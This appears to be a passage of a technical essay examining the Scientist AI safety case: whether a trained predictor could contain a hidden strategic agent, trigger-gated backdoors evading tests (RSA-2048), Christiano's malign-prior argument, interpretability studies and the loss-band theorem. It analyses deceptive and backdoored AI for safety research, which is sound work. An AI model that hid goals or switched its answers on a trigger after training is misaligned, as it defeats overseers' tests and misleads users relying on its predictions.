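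A toy version shows when this works. Let the output be

g × (correct answer) + (1 − g) × (steering answer),

where g = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and z = 10 + b × t. The signal t is 1 if the query contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. With b = −20, the network gives almost exactly the correct answer without the trigger and almost exactly the steering answer with it. If no training query contains the trigger, the slope of the loss with respect to b is zero, and the objective never changes b.

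A penalty on large weights would push b toward zero. If it shrinks b by 0.01% at each step, b goes from −20 to about −0.001 after 100,000 steps, and the trigger stops working. Updates meant for other tasks could also disrupt b if those tasks share the same weights. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore has force, but only because of the penalty and the shared weights, neither of which comes from a strictly proper objective. They say that this part of their case depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive.

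### Are plain programs simpler?

A predictor with its own goals seems to contain a plain predictor plus a goal and a planner. If training favours short programs, it should favour the plain predictor. Scientist AI's prior also favours short theories, but that prior helps determine the posterior the network has to match and doesn't penalize long programs in the network's own weights.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give a reason why a deceptive agent might have a shorter description than an honest one. An honest agent must store the whole training objective as its goal, while a deceptive one can store any goal and look up the training objective in its surroundings. The difference in length could be large if the objective is a full account of human values. It is much smaller for a predictor, because "report the posterior" is a short instruction.

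Counting goals gives a different result. Suppose the network learns a general problem-solver with a goal attached, and each bit in the goal halves the program's weight. If the goal of answering accurately takes 20 bits, it receives about a millionth of the total weight, and the other goals share the rest. Many of those would also lead to accurate answers in training, provided they concern the distant future and the program can detect that it is in training. The count doesn't apply if the network computes posteriors without such a problem-solver. Gradient descent may not follow either calculation, since it changes the network's parameters a little at a time and can find only programs that it can reach through such changes.

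Cohen and Hutter also argue that a hidden agent that exists because it helps the network predict could treat the network's computation as its entire world, which ends when the network outputs its answer. To plan beyond that, the agent would need a model of how its output changes events on Earth, although it has never observed such an effect. The beliefs behind deception would have to include this model, which makes them more complex and so less likely to arise.

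That reply fits a system that imitates people better than it fits Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to learn what would happen if the system released each of its possible answers. Training therefore requires most of the model that Cohen and Hutter consider an unlikely extra. A hidden agent would still have to connect those released answers with its own choices, which accurate prediction doesn't require.

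### No memory between queries

Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor as stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current query and it keeps no writable memory between queries. This blocks some strategies a hidden agent might use, such as counting the queries it has answered, remembering what it told a user yesterday, or refining a plan over many queries. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues single out memory across runs as an important special case, because it would let a program work out the training objective faster than training corrects its goal.

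Coordination doesn't always need memory, though. The weights are the same for every query, so a rule stored in them, such as "understate the risk whenever this bank comes up", would apply each time without any record of the other queries. The condition x can also act as an external memory if the surrounding code puts earlier answers or new documents into it, and a date in x may show that training has ended. Statelessness limits what a hidden agent could learn after training, but it wouldn't remove a plan that was complete when training ended.

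### What an exact Bayesian avoids

An exact Bayesian averages over its hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and never commits to just one. Suppose an honest hypothesis and a treacherous one have made the same predictions for years, so the odds are still at their prior value of 4 to 1 in favor of the honest one. On a new query, the honest hypothesis gives harm a probability of 0.6 and the treacherous one gives it 0.01. The Bayesian answer is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.48. If the harm occurs, the odds in favor of the honest hypothesis rise to 240 to 1.

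The total damage is also limited. If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, the Bayesian mixture assigns any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns it. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. For w = 0.001, the limit is 6.9 nats. One bad answer can still fit within this limit. If the treacherous hypothesis starts with 999 times the weight of the honest one, the mixture's answer to the same query is about 0.011.

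In 2016, Paul Christiano described a more exotic version, which Cohen and Hutter reconstruct. Some hypotheses that fit our data might describe intelligent beings in another universe who broadcast data matching ours, so that a predictor gives weight to their universe, and later insert well-timed errors. If such hypotheses dominated the posterior, the exact Bayesian answers would be corrupted, and a perfect predictor would have to reproduce them because the optimum is unique. Christiano considered this possible but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from some distribution over worlds worth manipulating. A hypothesis that samples directly from that distribution explains the data equally well and is simpler because it leaves out the beings.

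An agent described by a hypothesis is different from an agent in the network's weights. Bengio and colleagues emphasise that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If the evidence pointed to a hidden schemer, the correct posterior would give a higher estimate of the harm. Averaging over hypotheses protects a Bayesian predictor, and a network that matches the average has the same protection in its answers. But gradient descent produces a single program to compute that average, with no averaging over programs. If that program is strategic, it fully controls any answer the optimum doesn't determine. Developers could train several networks and act only when the networks agree, which would help unless the training method tends to produce the same flaw each time.

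### Different algorithms for one task

Small networks trained on the same task can learn different computations. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Many of the networks arranged the 59 numbers around circles, but they used the circles in two different ways.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, like adding hours on a clock. This requires multiplying coordinates, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice the midpoint is in. If the numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and hard to classify, so networks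 combine several circles.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks with perfect accuracy, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention.

| | Ordinary attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's sensitivity to each input | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance (low if the correct answer's score depends on the gap between the inputs) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
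| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

Varying the strength of attention produced a sharp transition from one algorithm to the other. Only about a third of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms used by the remaining networks for later study.

These networks choose the same correct sums, but with different levels of confidence. The Pizza network's score for the correct sum drops when the inputs are nearly opposite, which helped the researchers recognise it. The experiment therefore shows different algorithms near the optimum, where small differences in the outputs can still reveal them. At the exact optimum, the outputs would be identical and could not show which algorithm produced them.

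How different the algorithms are also depends on how abstractly we describe them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock, Pizza and simpler networks all carry out one abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on one circle, and combining several circles identifies the sum.

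McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five randomly chosen circles are enough for a modulus of 59 to give the correct sum a lead of 0.5 over every other sum with 90% probability. Nine are enough for a modulus a thousand times larger. In networks trained on moduli of very different sizes, the number of circles closely followed a logarithmic curve.

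This result suggests that training selects from a narrower range of programs than the objective allows, which is somewhat reassuring. However, programs that share an abstract procedure can still differ in whether they have their own goals. The plain and strategic programs, for example, both fit the description "compute the posterior and output it".

### Beliefs inside a network

Other experiments test whether the posterior itself can be found among a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from a source that moves between three hidden states. After each sequence, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each state, and these probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They fitted a linear map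 from the network's 64 activations to the three probabilities, and the fractal appeared in the map's output, including on the 80% of the data held out from the fit. When they shuffled which sequence went with which probabilities, the fractal collapsed to a point.

A second source produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and repeats. An ideal observer passes through 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next bit. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The information was spread over several layers and could not be recovered from the last one alone.

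So trained predictors can contain something close to the calculation that the plain program performs. They also carry information that their current answer doesn't reveal, in this case because it helps them predict later symbols. But the strategic program also computes the posterior, so finding a posterior inside a network is consistent with both programs. In the first experiment, the beliefs occupied a two-dimensional plane within the 64 dimensions, and the fit doesn't show what the rest was for.

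None of these networks needed a goal, and the researchers didn't look for one. The researchers could recognise circles and belief states because they had formulas to compare them with. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had a formal specification of optimization that a program could use to detect it in a network.

Behavioural tests can sometimes distinguish programs that receive the same score in training. Højmark and colleagues did this for o3 by changing its beliefs about its grader. Testers could similarly give a predictor queries implying that training is over, and compare its answers with posteriors they can compute exactly. Such a test would detect a program that changes its answers when it sees a certain date or news report, but not one that changes them only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, unless the testers had those factors.

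## How does the Scientist AI safety case use the unique optimum?

Testing a predictor's answers can't expose every hidden trigger, as the RSA-2048 example showed. The 2026 safety case therefore argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, not that such predictors are impossible. This argument still uses the unique optimum, but relies on it less than the 2025 argument did.

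In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described uniqueness as a property of existing methods such as GFlowNets. In the 2026 paper, they don't commit to a method. The formal uniqueness requirement, Requirement 3.34, applies to whatever objective the builders choose, and the rest of the argument covers any objective that meets it. Whether anyone can build such an objective for a model of the whole world is a separate question, and Bengio and colleagues list efficient approximation of the posterior among the open problems.

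*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, explains why the safety case needs more than a good optimum. It argues that a network with random weights has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which rarely arise by chance. The optimum has no goals either. The difficulty is to keep the network from acquiring goals during training. The safety case has a short result about the optimum and a theorem about every training step before it.

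### Safety in the limit

Both results concern a predictor used by a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a chosen harm both if the system releases it and if the system gives no answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by at least a threshold α.

Designers also set a limit, A_safe, on how much the deployment as a whole may raise the log odds of the harm. Suppose the harm has a probability of 1% if the system never answers, and 2% if it gives every answer the guardrail allows. The log odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89, an excess of 0.70. A predictor Q counts as dangerous if its excess, a_H(Q), is above A_safe. Both probabilities come from the posterior P_n.

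Let Q_t be the predictor after t steps of training. The limit result is

a_H(Q_t) → a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe as t grows.

It needs two assumptions:

- Convergence: the predictor's answers approach the posterior.
- Guardrail adequacy: a deployment guarded by the exact posterior is safe enough, so a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe.

A unique optimum doesn't guarantee that training converges to it, as the network with two weights showed. Even if training converges, small remaining errors can matter at the threshold. If the posterior puts the increase in log odds at exactly α = 0.1, a guardrail using the exact posterior withholds the answer, but one using a predictor that estimates 0.0999 releases it. Designers can avoid this by setting α slightly lower than adequacy requires. Convergence also concerns the queries that come up in use, and an attacker could search for the remaining errors. Bengio and colleagues leave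 such attacks outside the safety argument.

### A unique target can be a bad one

Guardrail adequacy is a claim about the posterior itself, and Requirement 3.34 does not help establish it. The guardrail can fail, for example, when small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system gives 50 answers, each raising the log odds of harm by 0.05. The guardrail allows them all. If these increases add up, the log odds rise by 2.5, which would raise a 1% probability of harm to 11%.

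Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a real deployment would have to establish how the individual increases combine. If the increases add, designers could divide the total limit among the answers. With A_safe at 0.7, an equal split among 50 answers would let each one raise the log odds by at most 0.014.

The calculation also assumes that saying nothing is safe. A medical system that withholds a warning about two drugs may cause harm, and Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis.

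A deeper difficulty is that the condition tests the posterior's adequacy using the posterior itself. Suppose a solvent is toxic but nothing in the data suggests it. The posterior probability of poisoning is then low whether or not the system recommends the solvent, so a_H(P_n) is close to zero and the condition holds, even though people who follow the recommendation get poisoned. Further training can't correct this, because the predictor is already at the unique optimum. Correcting it would take better data or a better prior.

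### Ten extra bits

The posterior would also be a bad target if theories with hidden agendas dominated it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that this is unlikely because the prior halves with every extra bit a theory needs. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" cut a theory's prior by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would probably need many more than ten. They also argued that planning would take computation away from prediction, so the theory would fit the data less well.

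Suppose an honest theory assigns some harm a probability of 0.5, and a version with a hidden agenda that takes ten extra bits to describe assigns it 0. If both fit the data equally well, the posterior probability of the harm is 0.4995, so the agenda makes almost no difference.

But there are 1,024 ways to add ten bits. If all of them described agendas that gave the same false answer, together they would weigh as much as the honest theory, and the answer would drop to 0.25. Most additions would not describe a working agenda, but the answer still depends on the combined weight of all the theories that give a false answer, and the factor of 1,024 is the honest theory's advantage over only one of them.

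The argument also compares two theories that are otherwise identical, whereas Christiano worried in 2016 about quite different hypotheses, which might be short to begin with. If a theory with an agenda is ten bits shorter than the honest one, the same factor favours it. Evidence can also cancel a ten-bit penalty, if ten observations are each twice as probable under the longer theory. And the prior doesn't penalize a goal in the network's own weights. The 2025 paper says only that hidden agendas in the posterior seem difficult and that more research is needed.

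### The loss-band theorem

Nobody can train a predictor to the limit. The main result of the 2026 paper, Theorem 5.26, therefore covers every step of training.

Random initial weights give a probability distribution over predictors. The theorem sorts these predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that the members of a band have about the same total disagreement with the posterior. It then uses two quantities, which the paper calls R_shell and C_bad:

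- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization.
- C is an enrichment factor, a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof starts at initialization, where the dangerous share of every band is at most R. Training multiplies that share by at most C, so it stays at or below C × R in every band. The overall probability is the average of these shares, weighted by how often training lands in each band. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the overall probability is also at most C × R.

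With C = 10, for instance, the numbers might be:

| Band | Dangerous share at initialization | Highest share after training | Trained predictors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 1% |
| Medium loss | 2 in a million | 20 in a million | 9% |
| Low loss | 5 in a million | 50 in a million | 90% |

The average of the third column is 46.9 in a million, and the theorem's bound is 50 in a million.

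Training makes accurate predictors vastly more common than they are at initialization. Sorting predictors into bands by loss keeps this increase out of C.

The proof doesn't use the unique optimum, and it would also work for an objective with many minima. The argument depends entirely on whether C × R is small, though formally C need only be finite. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says that accuracy and safety reinforce one another. The limit result supports this if the guardrail is adequate, but the theorem's bound stays the same throughout training, even as the loss falls and the predictor becomes more accurate.

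If the posterior is safe and is the only predictor with zero loss, then every dangerous predictor has a loss above zero. Suppose the loss is an average KL divergence, and the harm requires errors of at least 0.2 on queries with 1% of the training weight. By Pinsker's inequality, an error of 0.2 implies a divergence of at least 0.08 nats, so every dangerous predictor has a loss of at least 0.0008. Any predictor with a lower loss is therefore safe, and the safety case doesn't need to show that dangerous predictors are rare.

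This protection weakens as the relevant queries get less training weight. If they have a millionth of the weight, the threshold falls to 0.00000008 nats. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on a small artificial task, and it is one of the closest matches to an exact posterior so far. Its divergence was still about ten thousand times larger than this threshold. For predictors above the threshold, the safety case depends on R and C being small.

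### Capable networks are rare at random

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could do only with incredible luck. He said "not much" evil could come from such a network.

A typical random network is harmless because it is incompetent. But R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band, including the low-loss bands, which contain only accurate predictors that random weights almost never produce. Suppose that one random network in 10^10,000 has a low loss, and that one in 10^10,003 has a low loss and is also dangerous. These dangerous networks are extremely rare at initialization, but they make up a thousandth of the low-loss band, where training is meant to end.

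So the fact that ordinary random networks are harmless is not evidence that R is small. The relevant comparison is between two kinds of accurate network, and nobody will ever find either kind by drawing weights at random.

### Ten thousand errors

To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. The harm is a severe decline in the mental health of initially healthy users. They suppose that this takes 100 critical messages to each of 100 users, and that the guardrail has to wrongly approve every one. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is

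0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They call the 1% illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the low dangerous share in their example depends almost entirely on assuming that errors are independent. If one predictor in a billion has a single flaw that causes all 10,000 errors, such as treating every warm-toned message as safe, the dangerous share is at least 10^−9.

Common causes of this sort are likely, since a network uses the same weights for every query and can generalize only by treating similar queries alike. If it misjudges one gently manipulative message, it will probably misjudge others. A hidden goal would also be a common cause, as would a latent variable with the wrong meaning, such as "the user would say this is fine" instead of "this is harmless".

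An appendix to the paper replaces the count of errors with a geometric argument. The predictors in a band can differ from the posterior in many independent directions. In the simplest case, all directions are equally likely and one of them is harmful. Suppose a predictor is dangerous if at least 1% of its total squared error lies in that direction. The paper's formula then gives the following bounds:

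| Independent directions | Upper bound on the dangerous share |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | about 10^−17,840 |
| 1,000 | about 0.0009 |
| 100 | none |

Bengio and colleagues expect the number of directions to be enormous, because it is roughly the number of possible queries. But a network can't vary its answers in more independent directions than it has weights, and changing one weight can shift millions of answers together. Bengio and colleagues concede that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie along flat directions, in which predictors can vary widely without changing the loss much.

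### Can training favour dangerous predictors by accident?

The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training receives no signal about the effects a predictor's answers would have, so it does not directly favor dangerous predictors over equally accurate ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that it could favor them indirectly if danger happens to correlate with something that does affect training, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss.

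Suppose that, within a band, one predictor in a billion is dangerous and one in a hundred million lies in an unusually flat region of the loss. Suppose also that all the dangerous predictors lie in such regions. If training always ends in such regions, one trained predictor in ten is dangerous. The enrichment factor is a hundred million, although nothing in training rewarded harm.

Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of C to grow at most in proportion to the number of independent errors the harm requires, and they don't expect C to equal one. For 10,000 errors, C could be e^10,000, or about 10^4,343. A factor that large is harmless if R is 10^−20,000. But if a common cause makes R as large as 10^−9, the theorem gives no useful bound once C exceeds a billion.

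The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a reason to worry about both quantities. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses actions by their expected results. A commenter objected that the post's examples started with an advanced agent trapped in a box, whereas developers usually fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate. The reply was that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than collections of heuristics.

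If that is right, planners become more common as the loss falls, even though training never rewards a system for the consequences of its outputs. These planners need not be dangerous, since a system can plan its own calculations without having goals about anything outside them. Bengio and colleagues would add that a planner with harmful goals still has to make many coordinated errors, each of which the objective penalizes.

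### Starting from an existing model

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the theorem's guarantees require training from scratch, and that fine-tuning an existing model on the Scientist AI objective would lose them. Training from scratch at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, so LawZero plans two cheaper demonstrations. One trains small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch, and the other fine-tunes a larger existing model.

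The same algebra could be applied to the fine-tuned system, with the existing model as the starting point. R would then be the share of dangerous models among slightly different copies of a model that already imitates people, so the argument that random networks lack coherent goals would no longer apply. Bengio thought the fine-tuned version would probably be fine anyway and wanted to show by experiment that its honesty improves with more fine-tuning.

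In the same interview, Bengio listed adding noise to training among the properties that make the guarantees possible. The later paper claims only that noise may dilute an accidental concentration of dangerous predictors, and notes that the effect of noise on C still needs study.

### What the authors concede and how to test it

The safety case has a partial answer to hidden goals that doesn't depend on rarity. The predictor can answer directly or work with a component called the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements in plain language. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, and these probabilities feed into the final answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent that puts its plans into words would show up in these explanations. But as they conceded about ELK, a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words. For a goal that is never put into words, the safety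 case relies on the theorem, and therefore on R and C.

Nobody can compute either quantity directly, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They call the claim that R is small a conjecture, supported by a structural argument but not yet established for any specific harm. Designers can't reduce R by choosing a stricter limit, because lowering A_safe makes more predictors count as dangerous, which can raise R.

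The conjecture is least plausible for harms that take only a few errors. If wrongly approving one computer program is enough to cause harm, and 1% of the predictors in some band would approve it, R is at least 0.01. Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. LawZero describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee" and says it doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

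The Scientist AI safety case proposes two ways to look for counterevidence. Researchers could train many networks from independent random starts and search for dangerous ones within narrow ranges of loss, especially those where training tends to end. Finding many would count against the claim. Researchers could also compare networks with the same loss and check whether gradients, curvature or the state of the optimizer predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, C may be large.

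Both tests need a proxy for danger, because danger is defined using a posterior that nobody can compute. Even if none of 1,000 trained networks were dangerous, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, so the result could not confirm numbers like 10^−20,000. Independence is easier to test. On small problems with a known posterior, such as Feder and Urbanke's coin sequences, researchers could train a thousand networks and count how often errors on related queries occur together.
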